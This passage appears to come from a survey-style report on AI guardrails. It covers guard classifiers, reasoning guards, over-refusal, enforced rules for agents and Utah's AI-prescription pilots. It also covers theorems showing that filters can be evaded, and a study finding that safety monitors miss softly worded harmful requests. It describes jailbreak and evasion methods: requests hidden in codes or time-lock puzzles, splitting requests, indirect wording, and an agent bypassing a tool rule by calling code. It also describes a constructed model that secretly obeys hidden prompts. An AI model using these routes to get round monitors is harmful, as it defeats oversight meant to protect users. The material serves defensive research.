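Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations with classifiers for chemical weapons. The second is the share of queries flagged during a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. In the researchers' table, separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it.

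The gain in robustness from the last step is also uncertain. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and they would have found one or none nearly half the time by chance. The organisers had also changed the protected model between rounds, and for the last two designs they had changed the questions and rewards too. The test does support the conclusion that an eightfold cut in computation did not noticeably weaken the defence.

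No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Bounty participants had not found one for the cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. If bounty participants find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

### Guards that reason before they decide

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a label. GuardReasoner, released in 2025, writes about 270 tokens for each exchange it checks, which makes it slow. Two newer guards keep the training method but leave out most of the written reasoning.

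In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained their guard, CoLaGuard, to write its reasoning in steps. They then replaced the written steps one at a time by feeding the network's last activations back in as the next input, so the computation continued without producing words. The finished guard takes six of these hidden steps before giving its labels. It matched GuardReasoner's average accuracy and ran 12.9 times faster.

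Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, started from GuardReasoner's own parameters and let the guard stop as soon as it assigned a high enough probability to the end of its reasoning. They measured accuracy as F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The table gives some of their results as percentages.

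| Guard | Reasoning | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | None | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, looser labels | None | 83.7 | 78.8 | 54 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard 8B | Hidden | 79.4 | 81.7 | 59 ms |
| RealGuard 8B | Hidden | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

Written reasoning seems hard to justify on these numbers. RealGuard is about 14 times faster than GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate, and Qwen3Guard comes close without reasoning. When a third task, recognising refusals, is included, their averages are 84.9 and 84.5. RealGuard takes only 1.6 hidden steps on average, so most of the reasoning's benefit probably comes from the trained parameters rather than extra computation at inference.

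One reason to keep the text is that people can inspect it. Liu and colleagues trained a separate component for this purpose, which writes an explanation on request in about a quarter of a second. Another language model judged up to 88% of the explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not give the actual cause of the decision.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests whether better-organised reasoning helps, using a guard called ARBITER. Before labelling a request, ARBITER writes a short argument that the request is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It takes 0.664 seconds per request, compared with 0.067 for a version without reasoning. At these speeds, ten million requests a day would need about 77 graphics cards instead of 8, although batching requests would reduce both numbers.

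Islam and colleagues trained a separate version of ARBITER on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. Across the nine comparisons with a guard that had no reasoning, F1 changed by between −3.2 and +6.3 points. Two versions gained most on the dataset they were trained on, while the version trained on ToxicChat gained more on the other two. However, ARBITER also used a training method that gives the final label more weight. When the researchers used ordinary training and a simpler kind of reasoning, the guard did worse than the one without reasoning in all nine comparisons. They attribute this to the many reasoning tokens, which in ordinary training outweigh the few that state the verdict. They did not test the new training method without reasoning, so it is unknown how much that method contributed to the gains.

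The written comparison also did not always support the label the guard then gave. Two people read 200 examples and found this mismatch in about 15% of them.

A slow guard could still be the second stage of a cascade. If a probe passed 5.5% of traffic to GuardReasoner, the average added delay would be about 44 ms, although the users whose traffic was passed on would wait the full 0.8 seconds.

### Over-refusal and output-aware guards

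How often a guard blocks harmless requests depends heavily on the test set. The version of ARBITER trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 6.2% of those in WildGuardMix's test set, but 38.5% of those in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. This may be because WildGuardMix and AEGIS2.0 draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. An operator who installs a ready-made guard also adopts the policy behind its training labels, and should test the guard on examples labelled under the operator's own policy.

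A guard that screens only requests can also err because the base model often gives a harmless answer to a harmful request, such as a refusal or a warning. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, regard this mismatch as the root cause of over-refusal in guards for models that handle images and text. Their alternative, OutGuard, uses the base model's activations to estimate whether its answer will be harmful.

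OutGuard trains a small classifier for each layer of the base model, keeps those that do well on validation data and takes a majority vote. Its training examples fall into four groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, harmful requests it answered with a warning, and harmful requests it answered harmfully. Only the last group counts as unsafe.

With LLaVA 1.6 as the base model, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful answers and blocked 7.5% of safe ones. Four existing guards blocked between 63% and 100% of the safe ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from the new labels rather than the classifier's design. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD, one of the existing guards, on those labels, it blocked 11% of safe answers, down from 63%, but missed 9.5% of harmful ones, up from 0.3%.

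The measure favours OutGuard because it counts blocking a harmful request as a mistake whenever the base model would have refused anyway, even though the user loses very little in that case. XSTest is a better guide to what users lose, because the prompts that Li and Zhan took from it, adding a generated image to each, are all harmless. OutGuard blocked 58% of these prompts on LLaVA and 63% on Qwen 3.5, which is far too strict for a public service, though the other guards blocked between 71% and 100%.

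Output-aware guards also depend more on the base model. If fine-tuning weakens the model's own refusals, a guard on requests still blocks what it blocked before, but an output-aware guard has to catch many more harmful answers. The exchange classifier is a compromise because it can block a plainly harmful request immediately and wait until the answer begins to judge a doubtful one.

### When most flags are false

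Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its guard flags 5,000 exchanges, including 90 of the harmful ones. The other 4,910 flags, about 98% of the total, are false, even though the guard wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

This effect doesn't show up on test sets because they contain a much larger share of harmful examples. On a set that was half harmful, more than 99.9% of the same guard's flags would be correct, and its F1 would be about 95, compared with 3.5 on the traffic above. F1 scores like those in the previous table are useful for ranking guards, but not for predicting what share of a guard's flags will be correct in use.

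Whether 4,910 false flags are acceptable depends on what the service does after a flag. If a flag only stops one answer, a few thousand people in ten million exchanges have to rephrase a question or look elsewhere. If a flag suspended an account, the service would suspend about 55 innocent users for every guilty one. Adding a reviewer who dismissed 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones would leave about 245 false flags and 81 true ones, so three quarters of the remaining flags would still be false.

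The share of flags that are false also changes with the amount of harmful traffic. If an organised group increased the number of harmful exchanges from 100 to 10,000, the same guard at the same threshold would produce about 13,900 flags, and 65% of them would be correct.

A guard's misses are much harder to count than its false alarms, because nobody reviews the exchanges it doesn't flag. In the first example, the guard misses ten harmful exchanges, and someone checking unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about a million to find one.

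## Explicit written rules around decisions and tools

A written rule can forbid a payment above $500 or a dose above 40 mg, and ordinary software can check it without estimating how harmful the action is. Such rules are especially useful for agents, which are language models that call programs, known as tools, to send email, move money or run code. A tool call is easier to check than a paragraph of advice because it names the action and lists the details in separate fields.

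### The parts of a rule

A rule needs a trigger (the event that makes the software consult the rule), a condition to test, and a response if the condition holds. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small programming language around this structure. One of their rules covers bank transfers:

- Trigger: the agent is about to call the transfer tool.
- Condition: the recipient is not a family member.
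- Response: ask the user to confirm.

A rule can have several conditions, and the software responds only if all of them hold. It can also respond by stopping the task, running a predefined action, or showing the model which rule it is about to break so that the model can plan again.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son:

1. The language model plans a call to the transfer tool, with Bob as the recipient and 100 as the amount.
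2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs and finds the rules that a transfer triggers.
3. A short function looks for the recipient among the user's family members.
4. Bob is there, so the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead.

If the payment is for a new employee who is also called Bob, the condition is true, and the money moves only if the user approves. This works if the function compares account numbers. If it compares names, it can't distinguish the employee from the son.

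A spending cap has to take earlier calls into account. Under a rule that blocks any transfer above $500, an agent could still send $2,000 in four transfers. AgentSpec's conditions can read the agent's previous actions, so a better rule would require

amount already sent + new amount ≤ 500.

### Enforced rules and instructions

An operator could instead write "ask before sending money outside the family" in the system prompt. The model would probably comply most of the time, but no separate software would stop the transfer if it didn't. Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment also showed that such an instruction can lose its effect as more text follows it. The length of the conversation doesn't affect an enforced rule, because the rule runs in separate code.

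A rule on a tool works only if the agent has no other way to take the same action. If the agent can also run Python, it might log in to the bank's website directly, and a rule triggered by the transfer tool would not apply. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the password in a gateway that checks every request. Amazon's AgentCore service has such a gateway, with rules written in the policy language Cedar. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits.

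When AgentSpec responds by prompting the model to plan again, the interruption is certain, but the next step still depends on the model.

### What AgentSpec achieved

Wang and colleagues tested rules on three kinds of agent. They wrote one set by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model write another.

| Agent | Risky cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | Caught over 90% of risky programs | Caught 87% |
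| Controls a robot arm | 250 | No hazardous task completed | Caught 71% |
| Drives a simulated car | 8 | Obeyed the law in all 8 | Obeyed it in 5 |

(For the robot arm, the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that o1's rules stopped. That figure is probably the precision, the share of interventions that were justified.)

The share of risky programs that hand-written code rules flag depends on what counts as risky. In response to the 750 instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two of the 25 risk categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Leaving out those categories raises the share to 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

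The rules were written from descriptions of the same 25 categories, so the test shows that rules can stop dangers people have already described, but it is weak evidence that they can stop new ones.

Checking the rules' conditions took only 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the code agent ran for an average of 25 seconds and the robot agent for 10. A rule that requires the user's confirmation also adds the time the user takes to respond.

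### Gaps in forbidden and permitted lists

The rules that o1 wrote listed what was forbidden, so their gaps let harm through instead of blocking something harmless, as gaps in a list of permitted things would. For example, a rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files and folders in its examples, so it missed others that were just as important.

Rules about code are particularly prone to missing cases, because a program can do the same thing in many ways. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but that search would miss `os.remove`, which also deletes files in Python. Their rule against untrusted websites checks addresses against a permitted list, so it does not have to name every dangerous site. The rule still checks only the program's source text, and they acknowledge that tracing how data moves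 through the program would make detection more accurate.

The robot's rule against pouring also uses a permitted list, so the robot may pour only into objects marked as safe to wet, such as a houseplant. This one rule prevented 96 of the 250 risky scenarios, including pouring water onto a laptop. It would also stop the robot from filling a new vase until someone added vases to the list.

### Utah's list of acne treatments

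On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company's clinicians make decisions about any other medicine.

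The clearest enforcement is legal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla from certain rules only for the services in its approved proposal. The company cannot widen that proposal alone, because any change needs written approval and the signatures of all parties.

Physicians provide a second check, which loosens in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

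1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

Each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are easy to check, but small patient numbers limit what they can show. If one patient in 200 had a serious reaction, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing no serious reactions among 500 patients.

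Public accounts are less clear about how the software enforces the list. The app might offer the model a fixed menu, or check each prescription against the list before sending it to a pharmacy. Either would make the list a hard constraint. If the list were only in the model's instructions, it would be a soft constraint, and from the second stage onward a forbidden prescription could reach a patient before any physician saw it.

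Doctronic, which runs an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, has published more about its software. According to Medical Economics (2026), the system renews a drug only if a human clinician first prescribed it and it is on a list of roughly 190. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes further checks on the patient's prescription history, allergies and drug interactions, using outside databases. Any warning sends the patient to a physician.

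A cautious drug list can also partly make up for missing information. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and includes the list's design as a mitigating consideration.

### Exact rules with inexact conditions

A list of permitted drugs limits what a patient can be prescribed, but it does not ensure that the drug is right for the patient. Nolla's pilot covers only mild or moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how the app analyses photographs of the patient's face and produces a severity score. If the score understates the severity, a patient with severe acne could receive a permitted treatment that is wrong for them.

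Many written rules have this form. The response is exact, but a learned model has to decide whether the condition holds.

| Rule | How software evaluates the condition |
|---|---|
| Never exceed 40 mg a day | Arithmetic on the prescription |
| Prescribe only listed drugs | A lookup |
| Refer patients with severe acne | A score from photographs |
| Alert a clinician to signs of mania | A judgment about what the patient writes |
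| Never give dangerous advice | A judgment about the answer and the patient's situation |

The third and fourth rules come from real pilots. For one pilot, run by the company Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce lists exact limits, such as no new treatments and no dose changes, and requires immediate review by a clinician if there are signs of mania or suicidality. Software can enforce the limits by comparing the renewal with the old prescription, but to trigger a review it has to recognise a symptom that the patient may not name.

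Even the dose rule can miss an excessive daily total if it checks only single doses, since three doses of 20 mg would each pass but add up to 60 mg a day. The software also needs the dose as a number in a known unit. If the model writes "take two of the white ones", something has to work out which tablets these are before the software can calculate the dose.

Software cannot check a rule like "Never give dangerous advice" with arithmetic, so in practice it enforces a threshold on a guard model's score, and the rule is only as reliable as that model. The rule is also less transparent than it looks, because no one can tell from reading it which answers it will block.

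#### Rules for conversations

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, combines exact and learned parts in the same way. Rebedea and colleagues described it in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023). A designer defines kinds of message, such as "asks for medical advice", with a few examples of each, and writes flows that specify what should happen next. When a user sends a message, the toolkit does the following:

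1. It finds the stored examples closest in meaning to the message.
2. A language model uses those examples to decide what kind of message it is.
3. If a flow covers that kind, the flow determines the next step, such as a fixed reply that refers the user to a doctor.
4. If no flow applies, the language model chooses the next step.

The fixed reply is fully predictable once the flow starts. But when a user writes "my chest feels tight since I started these", the flow starts only if the language model classifies the message as a medical question.

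### Fixed rules for clear cases, a language model for the rest

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts patients with endometrial cancer, which begins in the lining of the womb, into four risk groups. Medical guidelines settle some cases outright. For example, a tumour with a certain kind of mutation in the POLE gene counts as low risk even if its cells look aggressive under a microscope. Neural networks that combine all the evidence can get such cases wrong, because the mutation is rare and the appearance of the cells usually matters a great deal.

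The design is

D(x) = G(P(x), R),

where P extracts evidence from the patient's data x, R is a set of 12 written rules, and G applies the rules to reach the decision D. Unlike the basic formula C(x, f(x)), this leaves no finished decision from the network for the rules to correct. The system works as follows:

1. Three components report on the tissue images, the molecular data and the clinical record. Frozen networks process the images and, where necessary, the molecular data.
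2. Software converts the reports into fields such as tumour type and stage, and compares them with the rules.
3. If one or more "hard" rules match, the one with the highest priority decides the risk group, and the language model cannot change it.
4. Otherwise, the software consults a fixed table from the guidelines. Only if the result has low confidence does a language model reason about the case, using relevant guideline passages.
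5. A final check compares the decision with the rules that matched and corrects any contradiction.

Of 541 patient cases, hard rules decided 279, and the other 262 went to step 4. The table compares the full system with simpler versions and with the best conventional network. "Violations" is the share of cases in which the decision contradicted a hard rule that should have settled the case.

| System | Accuracy | Violations |
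|---|---|---|
| Best conventional network | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
| Written rules alone | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Rules and a simple statistical model | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5 72B | 79.1% | 0.9% |

Changing the language model had no effect on violations, which is good evidence that the hard rules work independently of it. Accuracy depended heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5, the system did slightly worse than the written rules alone, and with Llama 3.3 it did no better than a simple statistical model. Using a language model in the grey zone is therefore worthwhile only if it is good at this particular task. Applying rules to GPT-4o's finished answers removed every violation but left nearly half the answers wrong, since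 most errors were in cases that no hard rule covered.

#### When the evidence is wrong

A hard rule cannot fire if the system fails to detect the feature that triggers it. In an audit of 212 patients with a decisive molecular feature, the system missed the feature in 11. Six of these patients still ended up in the right group, so five decisions (2.4%) were wrong, none because of an error in the rules.

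The system was 98.6% accurate when it had direct results for the molecular markers and 85.2% accurate when it had to infer them from RNA. In a second set of 95 patients, it made 15 errors, all among the 20 patients whose tumour type it had identified incorrectly. In 14 of these, it placed a high-risk patient in a lower-risk group. Dai and colleagues derived the correct answers for this set from the same guidelines as the rules, so the test measures how well the system follows the guidelines rather than whether its decisions are medically right.

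### Conflicts between rules

Two rules can match the same case and require different responses. EndoGov gives each rule a priority number and applies the rule with the lowest number. If two rules with the same priority disagree, the system chooses the higher-risk group. In Cedar, one rule that forbids a request overrides any number of rules that permit it. AgentSpec applies the response of every matching rule, so if one response is to stop and another is to take a corrective action, the result may depend on their order.

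A priority order is easy to read but can give surprising results. In EndoGov's published table, the POLE rule has priority 1 and places the patient in the low-risk group at any stage. The rule that places stage IVB cancer, which has spread to distant organs, in the high-risk group has priority 4. A patient who meets both rules would therefore count as low risk. An oncologist could spot this by reading twelve lines and ask whether it is intended, which would be much harder to do by inspecting a neural network's parameters.

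The software may also differ from the written table. In the table, the rule that places tumours with faulty DNA repair in the high-intermediate group from stage II onwards takes priority over the rule that places every stage III tumour in the high-risk group. Yet the first rule determined the risk group in none of the 541 cases and the second did so in 54, which suggests that the software does not follow the published order exactly.

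Exceptions to rules also caused errors. Tumours with an abnormal p53 gene count as high risk unless they are at the earliest stage and have not invaded the muscle of the womb. The system's two violations came from applying this exception to patients who did not qualify. Both errors recurred with every language model because fixed software repeats its mistakes. This makes the errors easier to find and fix, but every similar patient gets the same wrong answer until someone corrects the software.

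### Tasks that strict rules block

With AgentSpec's hand-written rules, the robot arm completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%, a loss of about one in every 13 safe tasks it could previously do. Wang and colleagues consider this loss perhaps acceptable because the robot also stopped completing hazardous tasks.

Vague requirements produced much stricter rules. When the researchers asked o1 for a rule against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, it wrote one that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For the car, o1 wrote a rule that makes it stop abruptly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. The hand-written rule adjusts the following and stopping distances, so the car can slow down smoothly or overtake.

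The harm a strict rule does depends on what happens to the cases it blocks. When a rule blocks the robot, the robot fails its task. In Utah's pilots, a blocked patient sees a clinician, so the system can use rules that refuse many suitable patients. In *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), an Axios reporter asked Doctronic's system for a refill that was normally eligible. The system refused and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, so the refusal may well have been correct.

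## Can the judgment of harm be separated from the model?

Most of the constraint layers described so far assume that one component can produce an output while another decides whether it is acceptable. Suppose a clinic's software rejects every prescription above 40 mg. In the earlier notation, the system is S(x) = C(x, f(x)), and it issues no prescription above 40 mg, whether the model f is good, faulty or tampered with. Engineers can read the few lines of code in C, test them on every possible dose and change the limit in a minute, none of which they can do with the billions of parameters in f.

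A constraint that holds for any model still holds when the company replaces its model. The Simplex architecture relies on the same reasoning. Outsiders can also add such a constraint to a model they cannot examine, which is partly why *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters.

The argument for separation has four premises:

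1. The harm is visible at the point where the constraint looks.
2. Checking an output is easier than producing it.
3. The constraint fails on different cases from the model.
4. Nobody can run the model without the constraint.

The dose limit meets most of these conditions. The dose is a visible number, comparing it with the limit is easy, and the comparison does not fail on the prescriptions that confuse the model. Whether anyone can get around the check depends on who controls the software. A guard model that has to decide whether advice is dangerous may meet none of the four conditions.

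### Harm that the text does not show

A filter can judge only what it receives, so splitting a harmful request into smaller steps can get it past the filter. Harm can also be hard to see in a complete answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI-written business plan that reduces costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Each sentence may look like ordinary advice, and the harm comes when a company carries out the plan.

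Ball and colleagues prove a result about filters on outputs. They let H(z) measure the harm that an output z eventually does, with 0 for a harmless output. Neither the model nor the filter can consult H while running, because H represents what happens once somebody uses the output. For any model M, they show that there is another model M′, about as fast, and a measure of harm H′ that rates outputs of M′ as harmful. No efficient filter can tell those outputs from outputs of M, even if it uses more computation than the model. They conclude that in some situations the only way to find out how harmful an output is would be to carry it out in the world.

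Ball and colleagues choose both the model and the measure of harm in their proof, so it shows that undetectable harm is possible, but not that the usual kinds of harm are undetectable. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Working instructions for making a poison are dangerous because people can read and follow them, and a good filter can read them too. Harm is hard to recognise mainly when it depends on later events or on facts the filter does not have. A shield handles some later events by computing where an action could lead, but this requires a model of the car or the water tank, and nobody has a comparable model of what readers will do with a text.

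### When the checker is weaker than the model

Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Confirming that a list of a million items is in order takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting the list takes around 20 million. But if a request is written in a code that the model can decode and a smaller filter cannot, the filter has to judge the request without decoding its meaning.

Ball and colleagues make this idea precise using time-lock puzzles. Locking a message in such a puzzle is quick, but opening it takes a set amount of computation. Extra computers do not help, because the steps must happen one after another. Cryptographers have not proved that such puzzles exist, but they have several candidates, some of which may resist quantum computers.

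The theorem about input filters concerns a model, a filter and two kinds of user:

- The model takes t steps to run and answers some prompts harmfully.
- The filter sees each prompt first and runs much faster than the model. It can query the model during its own training but does not have the model's parameters when it runs.
- An innocent user, represented by a program G, sends many different harmless prompts. The filter must accept nearly all of them, since a filter that blocked everything would be useless.
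- An attacker, represented by a program G′, sends prompts that lead to harmful answers.

If time-lock puzzles exist, then for every such G there is a model M′ and an attacker G′, about as fast as G, for which the difference

|Pr(filter accepts a prompt from G) − Pr(filter accepts a prompt from G′)|

is close to zero. A filter that accepts 99% of innocent prompts then also accepts about 99% of the attacker's. If it blocks half of the attacker's prompts, it blocks about half of the innocent ones too. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and act on the message inside, and the filter does not.

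The 2025 paper contains related theorems under other assumptions. In the table, a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and "any practical filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
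| Screens prompts, while attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | Any practical filter |
| Screens prompts for a model with a public key | Public-key encryption exists | Any practical filter |
| Screens outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any practical filter |
| Rewrites prompts | A hidden mark in text can survive the filter's edits | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

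The results with keys are stronger in that they hold even against filters slower than the model, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

A later version of the same work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments with two guards, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let 34% of the prompts through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers put the prompts into simple codes, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma, depending on the code. These results fit the theory, but a prompt that gets past a filter may not produce a harmful answer. The paper's evidence that a leading model then gives a harmful answer is two examples with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guards also made many ordinary mistakes on the uncoded prompts, where no puzzle was involved.

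### What the theorems leave open

The input theorem establishes only that there is at least one model that no fast filter can protect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may seem contrived, since it has a special mode in which it looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the contents. They reply that an outside body that cannot examine a model needs a filter that works for all models. They add that attacks which looked artificial on paper have worked before, such as the one that took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

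These theorems are a fair objection to any claim of a guarantee, but they give no estimate of how often a filter fails in normal use. Most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful do not hide the request in a cryptographic puzzle, and the constructed model almost never enters its harmful mode on innocent prompts. A filter could stop 99% of the attempts people actually make without contradicting any of the theorems.

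The required gap in speed also grows with the model's running time. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the filter's running time as t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.75, the filter is a thousand times faster than a model that takes 10¹² steps, and ten thousand times faster than one that takes 10¹⁶. A guard that always uses a tenth of the model's computation does not fit this definition once the model takes enough steps. The same idea may well work against such a guard, because a puzzle only has to take longer to solve than the guard can run. But Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, which is more than the theorem establishes.

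#### Filters that can see inside

Greg Gluch, a co-author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the work began with the question "Can we align [language models] externally without understanding how they work inside?" and that the answer is no. But the input theorem does not rule out a component that reads the model's activations while it runs. The model has to recover a hidden request before following it, and a probe might detect the request at that point without solving the puzzle itself. Such a probe only partly separates the judgment of harm from the model, because it relies on the model's own processing. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to models' internals.

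Access to a model's internals does not solve the problem by itself. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters with and without this access on a range of models. Giving the filters more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate consistently levelled off above zero.

#### Is combined judgment any better?

Ball and colleagues interpret their results to mean that intelligence and judgment cannot be separated. Part of their argument responds to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. If the guardrail is much weaker than the system it oversees, an attacker may be able to hide requests from it. If the guardrail is just as capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system.

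A defender could answer that the second case is mainly a problem of extra computation. A guard as large as the model would roughly double the computation, which may be acceptable for a few high-stakes decisions. A system that is good at judging plans may also be less good at making them, so using it to replace the untrusted system could result in worse plans.

The theorems also do not show that a model with judgment built in would do better. In 2025, Fairoze and colleagues used the idea behind the puzzles to attack the public chatbots of Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral with coded requests. Ball and colleagues report that the models' safety training failed to recognise the requests, although the models could decode them and went on to answer. This failure of built-in judgment counts against relying on safety training alone at least as much as it counts against filters.

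Real attacks that use codes are also easier to stop than the ones in the proofs. A filter can reject text it cannot decode, though this inconveniences people with honest reasons for sending coded text. And if the model answers in ordinary language, a classifier can check the answer without decoding anything.

### How much a second layer adds

Since no filter catches everything, developers often use several. The usual argument is that one layer will catch what another misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that two layers miss. The share that both miss is

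p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both layers miss | Out of 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 (same misses) | 10% | 1,000 |

The second layer stops nine tenths of what gets past the first if their misses are independent, and none of it if their misses are identical. Even when it stops nothing, it uses computation and may refuse harmless requests that the first would allow. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), who give this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that a second layer still helps when misses are positively correlated, as long as it stops anything the first lets through. But an operator who multiplies the two miss rates without measuring the overlap may underestimate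 the combined miss rate by a factor of ten.

### Monitors that miss what the model answers

The same formula applies to a guard and the model it protects, because harm occurs only when the guard misses a request and the model also answers it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how much these failures overlap.

The experiment used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions with the same aim, worded indirectly, directly or bluntly. Language models checked that the aim stayed the same, and two people confirmed it on a sample. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, then responded to every version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

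Gemma answered far more requests when the wording was softer: 12 of the blunt ones, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form. For 86% of these requests, two graders both rated at least one answer as harmful, so the softer versions were not just milder questions.

Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests: four guards that read the text, two probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Each had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of indirect requests that each monitor flagged, then how many of the 344 requests had a form that the monitor missed and Gemma answered.

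| Monitor | Flagged, when Gemma refused | Flagged, when Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

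Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the most important ones to catch. An ordinary test would not show this. For example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma itself refused all but 12 of them.

Combining monitors helped very little. With both thresholds unchanged, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold loosened to flag the same share of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. All seven monitors together, limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts, missed 184, more than the best monitor alone.

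#### Why the failures overlap

Karne attributes much of the overlap to a shared tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one test, Karne took the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests and added it inside Qwen3Guard, without changing the text. The guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, but with this addition it flagged all of them. When Karne instead computed the difference from blunt and indirect versions of *harmless* requests, the guard flagged 96%, so it seems to have been responding largely to how a request was worded.

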